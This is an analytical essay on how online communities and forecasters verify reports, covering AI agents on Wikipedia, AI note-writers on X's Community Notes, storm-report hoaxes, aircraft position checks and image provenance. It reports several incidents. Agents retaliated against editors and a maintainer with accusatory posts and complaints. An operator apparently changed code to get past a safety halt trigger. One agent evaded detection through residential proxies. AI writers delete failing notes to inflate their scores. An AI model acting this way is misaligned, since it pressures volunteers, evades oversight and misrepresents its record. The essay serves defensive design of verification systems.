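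The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. He told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors' attempts to identify him. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, which makes its angry blog posts poor evidence of what it would have done without him. The agent's account is also unreliable, because it claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, which is hard to reconcile with The Wikipedian's dates.

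Accounts differ on whether editors stopped the agent with a trigger text, a string of characters that should activate a safety feature in Claude and make it halt. Gizmodo reports that this failed. The Wikipedian reports that the agent fell silent after a first attempt but kept writing after a second, and that an editor who searched the project's code history found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. An administrator blocked the account at around the time of the first attempt, so the silence is only weak evidence that the trigger text worked. If it did, it was effective only until the operator changed the code.

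After the second attempt, the agent posted a formal complaint on its talk page, accusing an editor of incivility and harassment and asking someone uninvolved to take the matter to a noticeboard. Editors then removed its access to the talk page too. Something similar had happened in February to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh closed a pull request from an agent's account, and the account responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. These disputes are lopsided because the reviewer has a reputation to defend, while the agent's account may be a week old.

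### Bot approval and the rule of 20 March

Wikipedia has used bots since 2002, mostly for repetitive jobs such as correcting common misspellings. One bot, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles in several language editions by 2013. Before running a bot on the English Wikipedia, an operator has to apply, describe the task and usually complete a supervised trial. The bot edits from its own account, and the operator is responsible for its mistakes.

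This process works well for a program with one fixed task, because a trial of 50 spelling corrections is a good guide to the next 5,000. A trial is a much weaker guide to how an agent that chooses its own subjects will behave. Editors also disagreed about whether the rules on "bot-like editing" covered agents at all, since an agent can work at a human pace. Their discussion had more than 140 comments when The Wikipedian described it.

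On 20 March the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text. The earlier guideline had banned only using them to write new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The vote was 44 to 2 or 40 to 2, depending on the published tally.

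The rule has two exceptions, both of which leave a person responsible for the text. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate articles from other language editions. The original block of TomWikiAssist came two weeks before the rule and did not rely on it. Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was worried about agents as well as people, and told Adair that an agent can run around the clock and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor.

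### Agents that nobody declared

On 19 March, the day before the rule took effect, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It was making AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignoring warnings and connecting through residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. It stopped when editors confronted it, and they blocked it. The Wikipedian names no operator.

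Even a large organisation can struggle to identify an operator. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it believed OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without seeking approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes its statement that almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to fetch data from other websites through it. None of this amounts to fabricated reports, but the foundation complained that the activity was difficult to investigate and attribute, even though it has server records that volunteer editors lack. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing what its agents had done.

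Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, and that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so it doesn't prove who runs the account.

### Does a ban remove the wrong agents?

The main objection to a ban is that it removes agents that disclose what they are and leaves those that hide it. TomWikiAssist answered truthfully about what it was, and editors blocked it. The next operator may decide not to disclose their agent. Lebleu acknowledged the problem, telling reporters that editors were lucky this agent operated openly, because others have reasons to hide.

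How serious this is depends on how many honest operators would hide their agents instead of giving up. Suppose 100 operators would declare their agents if Wikipedia admitted them, and another 20 would hide theirs whatever the rules. If a ban makes 70 of the 100 give up and 30 hide, the total falls from 120 agents to 50, but hidden ones rise from 20 to 50. With these invented figures, the ban saves editors work as long as a hidden agent causes them less than about 3.3 times as much work as a declared one. The ban would probably save work if most hidden agents were as clumsy as HermeneuticMind, but not if many were as patient as Zhemao.

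Supporters reply that without a ban, editors would have to disprove each claim before removing it. At three minutes a citation, an article with 20 citations takes an hour to check, while an agent can write another for less than a dollar. The 2025 rule on deleting unreviewed AI articles had already eased this burden by letting editors rely on signs they can spot in a minute or two. For example, a chatbot's remarks to its user, left in the text, are enough to show that nobody read the page properly. The March rule lets editors treat AI-written additions to existing articles in much the same way.

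This is a good argument where the AI writing is easy to recognise, though the ban also removes some accurate text, and a person whose style resembles a chatbot's may lose honest work. The ban is far less effective against an agent that writes well. One editor in the discussion thought that any participant could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected. Some editors also care about more than accuracy. Barkeep49, an influential pseudonymous editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write their content. That reason would hold even if agents made fewer mistakes than people.

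### AI writers on Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, deliberately admits AI agents to Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the corrections. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI accounts have been able to write notes since September 2025, and their notes carry a label that raters can see.

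Miller, Baxter and colleagues, staff who run the programme, describe its admission process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and it submits practice notes that X doesn't publish. Software then checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have links that work, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must resemble notes that raters have found helpful. The link check would catch many invented citations, but not a real page that doesn't support the note. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes, 28 dropped out before publishing any, and only five failed the resemblance test.

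After that, a writer's daily limit depends on human ratings. X calculates a hit rate by subtracting the writer's unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by all its notes, including those without a verdict. A writer with 22 helpful notes and 2 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 20% and can write the maximum of 500 notes a day. At 10%, the limit is 50. The main calculation covers 14 days, so older helpful notes soon stop counting. The short window matters more for agents than for people, because an operator can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the account.

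Established AI writers can raise their hit rate by watching their ratings arrive and deleting notes that are doing badly. Suppose a writer has 100 notes, of which 25 are rated helpful and another 10 are about to be rejected. Its hit rate will be 15% if it leaves those 10 up, but 25% if it deletes them in time, because a deleted note still counts towards the total but isn't subtracted from the helpful notes. X's own AI writer routinely deletes notes this way. Doing so saves raters' time, as Miller and colleagues explain, but it also makes the writer's notes look better than they are.

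AI writers now produce more than half of the Community Notes that readers see on X. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of notes rated helpful, and its notes received 22% of all ratings. People still contribute a good deal, and 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

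Comparisons of quality depend on which human notes the researchers choose. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* finds that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. But people can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that few raters see. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

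The AI notes had a handicap, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first, and it collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings instead, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all scored the AI notes higher on average. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a community facing easily fabricated evidence would most want help.

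Raters catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and raters kept it from appearing. But a rating measures whether people find a note helpful, and few raters can independently check a claim about a distant war. X has also trained a model on past ratings to write notes that people will like. Raters could approve persuasive mistakes more often as such models improve.

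The scheme also relies on the raters being people. X can admit AI writers because raters judge their work, but an operator who ran hundreds of undeclared agents as raters could help decide which notes appear. Those agents would need to build up histories of disagreeing with each other and then agree on the one note that mattered, which sleeper accounts could do.

### Attaching the record to the operator

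An operator who switches accounts may escape X's quotas or a Wikipedia block. R Street Institute noted that X hadn't published who was behind the AI accounts. X's own writer uses several of these accounts, and it produced over half of all helpful notes in June, so some of the eight busy contributors in May were probably X's. X's published code now lists its writer's accounts, so readers can judge the company's record as a whole, which they can't do for an operator who keeps several accounts separate.

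A community could go further and apply penalties to everything an operator runs. Suppose an operator has 50 accounts, each submits one false report, and reviewers have a 10% chance of catching any one of them. If the community bans only the accounts it catches, about 45 false reports get through. If it bans all 50 accounts after the first catch, an operator who submits the reports one at a time gets about 9 through. Submitting all 50 at once would avoid that limit, but reviewers would almost certainly catch at least one and could then withdraw everything the operator had submitted, including any honest work.

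The community also has to decide who an agent's operator is. Jacobs gave TomWikiAssist its instructions and could switch it off, so its record belongs with him more than with Anthropic, which supplied the model, or the developers of OpenClaw. When a company's own agents end up on other people's websites, the company is the operator. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that members of both parties at a US Senate hearing suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Liability could deter a large company that would not be deterred by losing a Wikipedia account.

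An agent's word isn't enough to establish who runs it. TomWikiAssist volunteered a full name for its operator, which put editors in a difficult position because Wikipedia forbids revealing other users' identities. Another agent could name an innocent person, who would then be blamed. The operator should confirm the link from their own account, as in Wikipedia's bot approval process. That account could be pseudonymous if it has a long record that the operator would hate to lose. A new account would be little better than no named operator, because without proof of personhood one person could invent as many operators as agents.

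None of this affects an agent whose operator never registers it, so operators need a reason to register. X gives them a feed of posts that users want checked and lets them submit up to 500 notes a day. An operator who declares an agent that writes Wikipedia articles gets only a block. Wikipedia could keep its ban on AI-written text and still let declared agents do work that people can check quickly, such as listing citations that don't support the sentences they're attached to. It could accept a longer list each week from an operator with a good record, and an operator whose agent invented problems would lose that allowance for all their agents.

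## Independent confirmation, and the time it takes

A community that doesn't know who runs an account can still look for someone else who saw the same thing. A second report is most useful when it is independent of the first, meaning that a mistake or lie in one doesn't make a mistake or lie in the other more likely.

Suppose no tornado has formed, but each of three storm spotters has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. If they err independently, all three will report it about 1 time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Now add a 1% chance that one operator runs all three accounts and is inventing the tornado. The chance of three false reports rises to about 1 in 100. Adding more accounts barely lowers that chance. Ten independent spotters would all be wrong about 1 time in 10 trillion, but if there is still a 1% chance that one person is behind all ten, the chance of ten false reports is about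 1 in 100.

Honest people can also make the same mistake. Three neighbours who see the same dark cloud at dusk may all misread it. Three people who repost one picture count as one witness at most, and iNaturalist's identifiers likewise all judge the same photograph.

The strongest confirmation comes from evidence that would go wrong for a different reason. Tornado warnings, for example, combine spotter reports with radar data, often within minutes. A spotter may mistake a ragged cloud for a tornado, but the cloud won't cause the same error on radar, and the spotter can still see close to the ground, where radar coverage is missing.

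### How a report reaches a forecaster

The National Weather Service has about 160 Doppler radars, according to EarthSky. They measure how fast rain and hail are moving towards or away from the radar, which reveals rotation in a storm. They can also detect debris thrown into the air by a tornado. But the Earth curves away beneath the beam, so a distant radar detects only the upper part of a storm. Forecasters depend on people to observe the lower part, and the SKYWARN programme has between 350,000 and 400,000 trained spotters.

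A weather spotter can report to the local National Weather Service office by phone, amateur radio, social media, a web form or the Spotter Network. An internal agency instruction, *The SKYWARN Weather Spotter Program* (2013), noted that reports from the web form and the Spotter Network arrived within a minute. It left the shift's lead forecaster to decide which reports to use and called this quality control "subjective".

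Forecasters often have little information for judging a caller's reliability. One local office asks callers to identify themselves as trained spotters. The Pittsburgh office issues no identity cards or spotter numbers, so a stranger on the phone can claim to have taken spotter training.

The Spotter Network requires more, since its software blocks members from reporting until they pass the test. By 2012 about 5,800 people had passed in nearly 15,000 attempts, according to Jans and Keen. In the forum thread *Spotter Network Training / Exam in Open Beta*, a self-described "noob" scored 17 out of 20 the first time and 20 the second. The test keeps out people who don't know what a wall cloud is, but it doesn't stop a liar who has studied, and an AI agent could pass it in seconds.

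A reply in the thread *Signing up to SpotterNetwork & quality of reports* explains that the network's reviewers check what a report says but can't plot it against radar. They would catch a "tornado" report that described only a scary cloud, but without radar they wouldn't notice if a spotter wrote "east" instead of "west".

The most reliable check comes after the storm, when a Weather Service team inspects the damage. A tornado usually leaves a narrow track with trees lying in several directions, while straight-line winds push most things the same way. The team estimates the wind speed from what broke and rates the tornado from EF0 to EF5. But a brief tornado over an empty field may leave nothing to inspect, and sometimes the team can't reach the damage. In November 2022 radar picked up debris from a tornado at Fort Chaffee, Arkansas, but the team couldn't survey the area because of a fire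 exercise, so the tornado's strength remains unknown.

### A hoaxer who matched the radar

In April 2007 someone began sending invented reports through the Weather Service's public web form, which accepted anonymous submissions. More than 25 came from the same computer in one weekend, when the service typically received 40 to 50 a month through the form. Insurance Journal reported at the time that the invented reports affected Milwaukee, La Crosse, Chicago and Lincoln, Illinois.

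On 25 April a report described a tornado causing damage and injuries in Blue Mound, Illinois. A local television station interrupted its programmes for about three hours, although its chief meteorologist thought the official warnings didn't match his own radar. The county did have severe weather, but the damage and injuries were invented.

Rusty Kapela, who worked in the Weather Service's office in Sullivan, Wisconsin, said that forecasters considered the radar, the state of the atmosphere and spotters' reports, and usually needed two of the three before issuing a warning. This rule works as a demand for independent confirmation when the errors are honest mistakes. If a spotter who doesn't know what the radar shows reports a tornado exactly where it shows rotation, the match is good evidence.

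The hoaxer could choose where to report. Tom Schwein, a Weather Service official, said the hoaxer's reports usually came when severe weather was already present, matched the satellite and radar data, and described damage that suited the structure of the storm. Somebody who picks the place from a radar map will match the radar every time, so the match is not evidence of honesty, and a forecaster who treated it as confirmation was in effect counting the same radar data twice.

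In 2007, fabricating a believable storm report took some knowledge of storms. An AI agent could now read the public radar feed, find the strongest rotation and write a report to match within seconds, for many counties at once.

### Two tornado emergencies in one week

A tornado emergency is the Weather Service's most urgent tornado warning. Forecasters usually reserve it for a confirmed tornado that threatens to kill people and cause catastrophic damage. The Little Rock office declared tornado emergencies on 11 and 15 April 2022. Things went wrong in different ways on the two evenings, although people often describe both as cases of false reports.

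On 11 April a storm with strong rotation was crossing central Arkansas, and forecasters had already issued a tornado warning based on radar. At 8:13 pm they raised it to an emergency. The National Weather Service's *Severe Weather Statement* (2022) described a "confirmed large and destructive tornado" near Olmstead. One of the reports behind the decision to raise the warning came from a Spotter Network account in Cleveland, Ohio, more than 800 miles away. It claimed that a large tornado was heading for Jacksonville and Cabot.

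The account sent five false reports to Little Rock that night and three to the office in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Dennis Cavanaugh, the Little Rock meteorologist responsible for coordinating warnings, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the report had contributed to the emergency, though he couldn't say how much. An emergency manager had also reported serious damage to homes behind the storm, but wind-driven hail had caused it.

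There was a tornado that evening. Navarro (2022) wrote in *Phantom tornado?* that surveys found no evidence of one on either day, but the National Weather Service's *NWS Damage Survey for 04/11/2022 Tornado Event* (2022) describes a weak one near Cato from 8:07 to 8:18 pm. The tornado uprooted trees along a path of nearly eight miles, with winds of about 90 mph. The forger therefore exaggerated a real danger.

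The account was a few months old and had hardly any history, according to the network's president, John Wetter, in FOX Weather's *Meteorologists battle storm of disinformation during severe weather outbreak*s. Its own reputation can't explain why anyone believed it. Cavanaugh said forecasters had come to trust whatever arrived through the network because it had been reliable for 16 years, with about 99% of its reports made in good faith. The new account benefited from a reputation that other members had earned. Forecasters couldn't see the sender's name, and every report carried the word "unverified", so the label couldn't help them tell true reports from false ones.

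The network noticed the problem a couple of hours after the storms passed and traced the account's internet address. Its holder said somebody had hacked her phone. She didn't provide the proof the network asked for, so it banned the account. False reports to the Weather Service are a federal crime, but Cavanaugh said his office had no direct interest in prosecuting and that involving the FBI would probably waste its time.

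The account had been able to type in Arkansas coordinates by hand. On 21 April the network stopped members from doing this, so reports now use the position of the member's device. Honest spotters, who had used manual entry to mark a tornado's location from a safe distance, can no longer do so. The change also stops only careless forgers, since software can fake a phone's position, as it did for the imaginary cars on Waze.

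In the second emergency, false reports of a tornado spread without anyone lying. On the evening of 15 April, a warning for north-eastern Arkansas cited emergency management as having confirmed a large tornado. Half an hour later, another warning cited weather spotters. People reported wrecked property and overturned cars, and a video seemed to show a huge funnel. The next day's survey found only damage from hail and straight-line winds, and the cars had crashed on a hail-covered road.

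Mike Smith Enterprises (2022), a meteorologist's blog, at first suspected false reports, partly because the radar had never shown debris. Wetter replied that the Spotter Network had carried only one report from that storm, and that it was sent in good faith. The radar may also have missed debris near the surface, because its beam was about 11,000 feet above the ground there, according to a participant in the forum thread *Bogus storm report in SW Missouri Sunday night*. AccuWeather's Jesse Ferrell thought the funnel was a harmless tube-shaped cloud that only a very experienced spotter would have recognised, especially in the dark.

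One violent hailstorm was behind all the evidence that seemed to confirm a tornado on 15 April: radar rotation, reports from a spotter and an emergency manager, damaged homes and overturned cars. Once people expected a tornado, they probably attributed the damage to one. The National Weather Service's *Arkansas Yearly Climate Summary (2022)* acknowledges that forecasters assumed tornadoes had caused the destruction. It adds that the rotation would have justified ordinary tornado warnings on both evenings anyway, so the bad reports mainly affected how alarming the warnings were.

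### Joke pictures in 2026

Most of the AI-generated tornado images that caused trouble in 2026 seem to have come from people who weren't trying to deceive forecasters. In Buena Vista County, Iowa, a resident sent the emergency management coordinator a picture of a tornado near Alta. The coordinator and the fire chief drove out to look for damage and found no sign that a tornado had touched down. Meanwhile, the Weather Service, which had seen the picture separately, phoned the coordinator's office. The sheriff's office later traced the picture to a joke among friends, according to Storm Lake Radio's *Buena Vista County Officials Urge Caution After AI Tornado Hoax*.

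Other people had reposted the picture as their own, and it resurfaced elsewhere in the state that weekend. Someone searching social media for a second witness would have found several people posting the same image.

The lack of other reports was better evidence. The sheriff pointed out that trained spotters were already in the area and that the highway beside the supposed tornado is one of Iowa's busiest two-lane roads at that hour. If five spotters would each see and report a real tornado there 60% of the time, all five would miss it only about 1 time in 100, unless heavy rain hid it from everyone. Although a forger can add false witnesses, it is hard to stop real ones from reporting. Checking for missing reports works best on a busy road in daylight and worst at night in empty country, where forecasters most need help. After the Arkansas case, Cavanaugh similarly said that more spotters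 reporting in good faith would make false reports stand out.

Four fake tornado pictures circulated in Ontario during and after a storm on 19 May that produced two real tornadoes around the city of London. Dave Sills, who directs the Northern Tornadoes Project at Western University, told CTV News that Environment Canada could end up issuing a warning because of such a picture, though he didn't say that it had. Because real tornadoes were nearby, a fake picture would have matched the radar without any effort by its maker.

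A fake tornado picture fooled the Weather Service in North Carolina. On 28 July a man in Burnsville received a tornado warning on his phone, made a picture of a funnel cloud with ChatGPT and sent it to friends on Snapchat with a joke about the television show *Family Guy*. A friend posted a screenshot on Facebook without the joke. It spread widely, and the Weather Service posted it too, according to Fohner in *Viral western NC tornado picture was fake, made by AI*. At least one person said the picture and the warning together had made them take shelter.

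That warning gave him the idea for the picture, so the picture didn't cause the warning. But once the Weather Service had posted the picture, anyone who saw both would reasonably have taken them for two pieces of evidence. Something similar happened on a larger scale on 15 April 2022, when each official statement made the next report more believable.

A fake can also affect the warning itself, even when it isn't made with AI. In the Missouri case that gave the forum thread its title, an amateur radio operator passed on a picture of a funnel cloud supposedly over the town of Gainesville. Forecasters saw rotation tightening on radar at the same time and issued a warning. A media meteorologist soon found that the picture had been on The Weather Channel's website since March 2022.

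In *Expectations Concerning Media Performance During Severe Weather Emergencies*, the American Meteorological Society asks broadcasters to confirm that storm reports, photographs and videos from social media are valid before sharing them. Under the Weather Service's 2013 instruction, local offices should refer false reports that seriously affect warnings to headquarters, which can arrange legal support. Referral helps only after the storm, and it is poorly suited to jokes. Cunningham (2026), in *Charges Uncertain After Fake Tornado Picture Stokes Fear in Belcourt*, describes another apparently AI-generated picture that frightened people in North Dakota in June. It was uncertain whether anyone would face charges.

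Checking also takes time that forecasters may not have. The head of the Weather Service's office in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, says his staff now have to slow down to examine pictures before they react, according to ESPN Sioux Falls. Local procedures can make a single picture less dangerous. In Buena Vista County, for example, sirens sound for an official warning or when police, firefighters or other trained officials report danger they can see, so one of those officials has to believe a resident's photograph before it can set off the sirens.

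### Checking a position by radio

Aircraft trackers have a physical check that storm spotters lack. Most airliners broadcast their identity, altitude and position about twice a second through ADS-B. The position comes from the aircraft's own satellite navigation, and the broadcast carries no signature, so anyone with the right transmitter can send a false broadcast. Sites such as Flightradar24 and the OpenSky Network collect these broadcasts from thousands of receivers worldwide, many of them in volunteers' homes.

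The sites can test a claimed position by comparing when the same broadcast reached different receivers, a method called multilateration. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). If an aircraft claims to be equally far from two receivers 90 km apart, its signal should reach both at the same moment. If somebody is sending the signal from a garage beside the first receiver, it will reach the second 300 microseconds after it reaches the first. Receivers whose clocks agree to within a microsecond can easily detect that difference.

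One pair of receivers narrows the transmitter's position to a curve, and another pair gives a second curve that crosses the first. Three receivers are usually enough if the altitude is known, and four if it isn't. Writing a more convincing message doesn't help a forger, because the receivers measure the signal rather than the message's content. The forger would have to fly a transmitter to roughly the right place or send each receiver its own precisely timed signal.

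The check also catches honest errors. Near war zones, jamming equipment can feed an aircraft false satellite signals, causing it to broadcast the wrong position. The arrival times still show where the aircraft is.

The test doesn't establish an aircraft's identity, since a small plane could broadcast an airliner's code from its own true position and pass. The volunteers who supply the arrival times could also submit false data. An operator could invent several receivers and make up times that agree with each other. Those times would conflict with the others in a region with many receivers run by honest volunteers, but nothing would contradict them where the operator's receivers are the only ones. Many cheap receivers also lack accurate clocks, so the sites correct them using broadcasts from other aircraft whose positions they already trust.

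Ships broadcast their positions through a similar system called AIS, but few receivers can pick up any one ship. An aircraft at 10 km altitude is above the horizon for receivers up to about 400 km away, while a ship's antenna 20 metres above the water drops below the horizon of a 50-metre coastal mast in less than 50 km. Far from land, a satellite may be the only receiver in range. Near the coast, the receivers mostly lie on one side of the ship, which makes the crossing point less precise. AIS signals are also harder to time accurately.

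Trackers therefore have to get confirmation from other sources. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, while live webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. The webcams were excellent independent evidence, but somebody had to think of checking them, whereas the timing check on aircraft can run automatically for every broadcast that enough receivers pick up.

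The Spotter Network's position data resemble AIS data in this respect. Since April 2022, the member's device has supplied the location, and nothing outside the device measures it.

### How long each community can wait

| Community | Time before someone must act | What can confirm the report by then |
|---|---|---|
| eBird (rare birds) | Days or weeks | Other birders who visit the site |
| Open-source investigators | Hours to weeks | Other recordings, satellite images |
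| Wikipedia | None for most edits, which appear at once | Usually nothing, though editors can check the citation afterwards |
| Tornado forecasters | Seconds to a few minutes | Radar, nearby spotters, perhaps a phone call |

eBird and the investigators can choose to wait because a late answer is nearly as useful to them as an early one. A rare gull that stays until Saturday may end up in twenty people's photographs. Wikipedia could hold back more edits too, but it chooses openness.

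Forecasters can't wait for confirmation, because a warning does little good once the tornado has arrived. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a five-minute delay in warning of a real tornado does 10. If the chance of a tornado is 30%, warning at once does 0.7 units of harm on average, since 70% of these warnings are false alarms. Waiting five minutes for a perfect check does 3 units on average. With these invented figures, waiting is better only when the chance of a tornado is below about 9%.

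That low threshold helps forgers, because they can trigger a warning without a good reputation or even a very convincing picture. A rotating storm might have a 5% chance of producing a tornado. If an anonymous report is only two and a half times as likely when there is a tornado as when there isn't, it still raises the chance to about 12%, enough to justify a warning.

False alarms may do more harm as they accumulate, because people start to ignore warnings. If the harm from a false alarm rose to 3 units, the threshold would rise to 23%, and forecasters would wait in some cases where they now warn. Cavanaugh worried about this kind of damage in Arkansas. A forger who sends many false reports can therefore harm people on nights with a real tornado.

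Forecasters can limit the problem by deciding whether to warn separately from how to word the warning. Rotation on radar can justify an ordinary warning without any spotter. Before calling a tornado "confirmed" or declaring an emergency, they could ask for two independent sources, such as a spotter with a known phone number and debris on radar. That rule might have kept the warning ordinary on 11 April 2022. It might not have helped on the 15th if forecasters had counted the spotter and the emergency manager as independent.

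A strict confirmation rule can also put people at risk. On 14 April 1996 a violent tornado tracked forty miles through Stone and Izard counties in Arkansas and killed seven people, and nobody reported significant damage until it was over. The Weather Service notes that such a tornado would probably still not get an emergency under its rules, for lack of confirmation from the ground. Radar confirmation can also come late. When a strong tornado struck near Sardis, Arkansas, in November 2022, its debris didn't show clearly on radar until the tornado had gone. People in its path would have depended on the ordinary warning, so that warning has to go out on weak evidence.

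### Random checks

A community that acts on reports before it can verify them can still check some of them afterwards. If it chooses which ones at random, no forger can be sure of avoiding a check, however ordinary the report looks.

The hobbyist described earlier valued a fake rare-bird report at $5 and could make one for about 50 cents. If checking always exposes a fake and unchecked fakes always get through, the share of reports checked determines how large the penalty must be to deter faking.

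| Share of reports checked | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $445 |
| 5% | $85 |
| 20% | $17.50 |

Raising the share of reports checked from 1% to 5% cuts the required penalty by four-fifths. The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. If checks expose only half of the fakes they examine, checking 5% of reports requires a penalty of $175 instead of $85. Forgers also have to know that the checks happen, so a community should publish the share of reports it checks but never which ones it will check next.

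If a forger has nothing to lose by losing the account, as may have been true in Ohio, the community would have to check more than 90% of reports before the fake stopped being worth 50 cents. Random checks therefore work best on people who value their record.

A community could check a bird sighting by sending a second birder to the site the next morning. Birds fly away, so one failed search proves little. If a second birder finds 60% of genuine rarities, an honest reporter will fail two checks in a row 16% of the time. An honest reporter would fail ten in a row only about 1 time in 9,500, provided they don't specialise in birds that soon move on. The checks are therefore better evidence about the reporter than about any single sighting. The community must also choose who goes, because a forger with several accounts would volunteer to confirm their own bird.

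If the community checks only 2% of reports, a reporter would need to submit 500 rarities on average to accumulate ten checks, which would take a long time. Reviewers could check a larger share of the reports that matter most and a small random sample of the rest. Without that sample, forgers would learn which kinds of report nobody checks.

Damage surveys aren't random, because teams go where people have reported damage. A false report of a funnel cloud over farmland may never get a visit. The Weather Service could also check a random sample of reports, perhaps by phoning the spotter the next day, asking for the original video and looking for other people who were nearby. At the Spotter Network's 2020 volume of 3,626 reports, a 5% sample would mean about 180 checks a year nationwide.

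Random checks would give forecasters a measured error rate for the network. Cavanaugh's figure of 99% good faith was an impression formed over 16 years, and after one night of false reports he said anything the network sent had become harder to trust. If 180 random checks found two fabrications, his office would know that the rate was probably between a fraction of 1% and about 4%, and could decide before the next storm how much weight to give an unfamiliar spotter.

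## Authenticating the recording instead of the reporter

A forecaster who knows nothing about a spotter might still be able to trust the spotter's phone. If the phone signed each picture with a signature nobody could forge, the forecaster would know that a camera had taken it, no matter who held the camera. Such provenance records appeal to communities that depend on strangers because they seem to make the strangers' reputations unnecessary.

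### How a provenance record works

Most provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Sony.

When a birder photographs a gull with a Google Pixel 10, the phone calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. The phone records in an entry that a camera created the file, adds the hash and signs the entry with a secret key. An attached certificate shows who authorized the use of that key.

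When the birder crops the picture, Google Photos adds and signs a second entry, which describes the crop, refers to the first entry and contains a hash of the new version. Under C2PA's guidance, the software must note in each record whether it created the file or opened an existing one. An AI image generator that follows the standard must also label its output as AI-made.

Anyone who receives the file can open it in a checking tool, which recalculates the hash, verifies the signatures and checks whether the certificates' issuers are on a trusted list. If somebody added an extra wing bar to the gull after the photo was signed, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

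The file no longer contains the uncropped original, so the viewer has to trust Google Photos' description of the edit. Apple (2026) objects that one compromised program in a chain of editing tools can mislead viewers. The objection is sound, though Apple sells a rival system.

In Apple's Reference Image system, the camera's sensor signs the raw pixel data before any other software can change it. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the phone keeps this data as a "digital negative". If the photographer later chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture and sign the result. The photographer can edit the ordinary photograph freely, and others can compare it with the reference image.

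### Where the records get lost

Leica sold the first consumer camera that could sign its pictures in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* lists Nikon, Canon, Fujifilm and Panasonic among the other camera makers with C2PA products. Support on other devices varies.

| Device | What it signs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
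| Google Pixel 10 | Every photograph from its own camera app | Other camera apps may not sign |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Photographs in a special mode | Costs $1,199 or more; at launch, no capture in the EU or China |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Pictures that AI made or edited | Doesn't sign ordinary photographs |
| Supported Sony cameras | Still photographs | Needs a licence at $24.99 a year |

Much of the evidence from wars is video, which Sony's system doesn't cover. In May 2026 Google announced video signing for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream (2026).

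Few of these records are likely to reach a reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* explains that iNaturalist strips C2PA data from uploaded photographs and doesn't save it separately, though it does save camera settings. eBird asks birders to preserve their photographs' metadata because it may need the metadata to verify images later. Spotter Network reports don't require a picture, and a camera's signature can't help a Wikipedia editor check whether a citation is invented.

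None of the four communities seems to publish the share of its material that arrives with an intact record. If a tenth of photographs start with a record, half of those records survive editing, and a tenth of the records that survive editing also survive the upload, reviewers would see a record on one photograph in 200.

### A genuine photograph of a false scene

A valid record shows that someone or something with access to a particular key signed the file, and that the parts covered by the signature haven't changed since. If the key is safe inside a camera that works properly, the record also shows that the camera made the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* limits checking tools to testing whether the statements are well formed, belong to the file and haven't been tampered with. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* says its reports verify how a photograph was made, not whether it shows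 what someone claims.

A signature may not even prove that a recording came from a camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an untrusted device can confirm only that it received certain pixels, not that they came from the camera's sensor. Apple's sensor-level signature confirms that they did, but a forger can still point the camera at a screen showing a fake.

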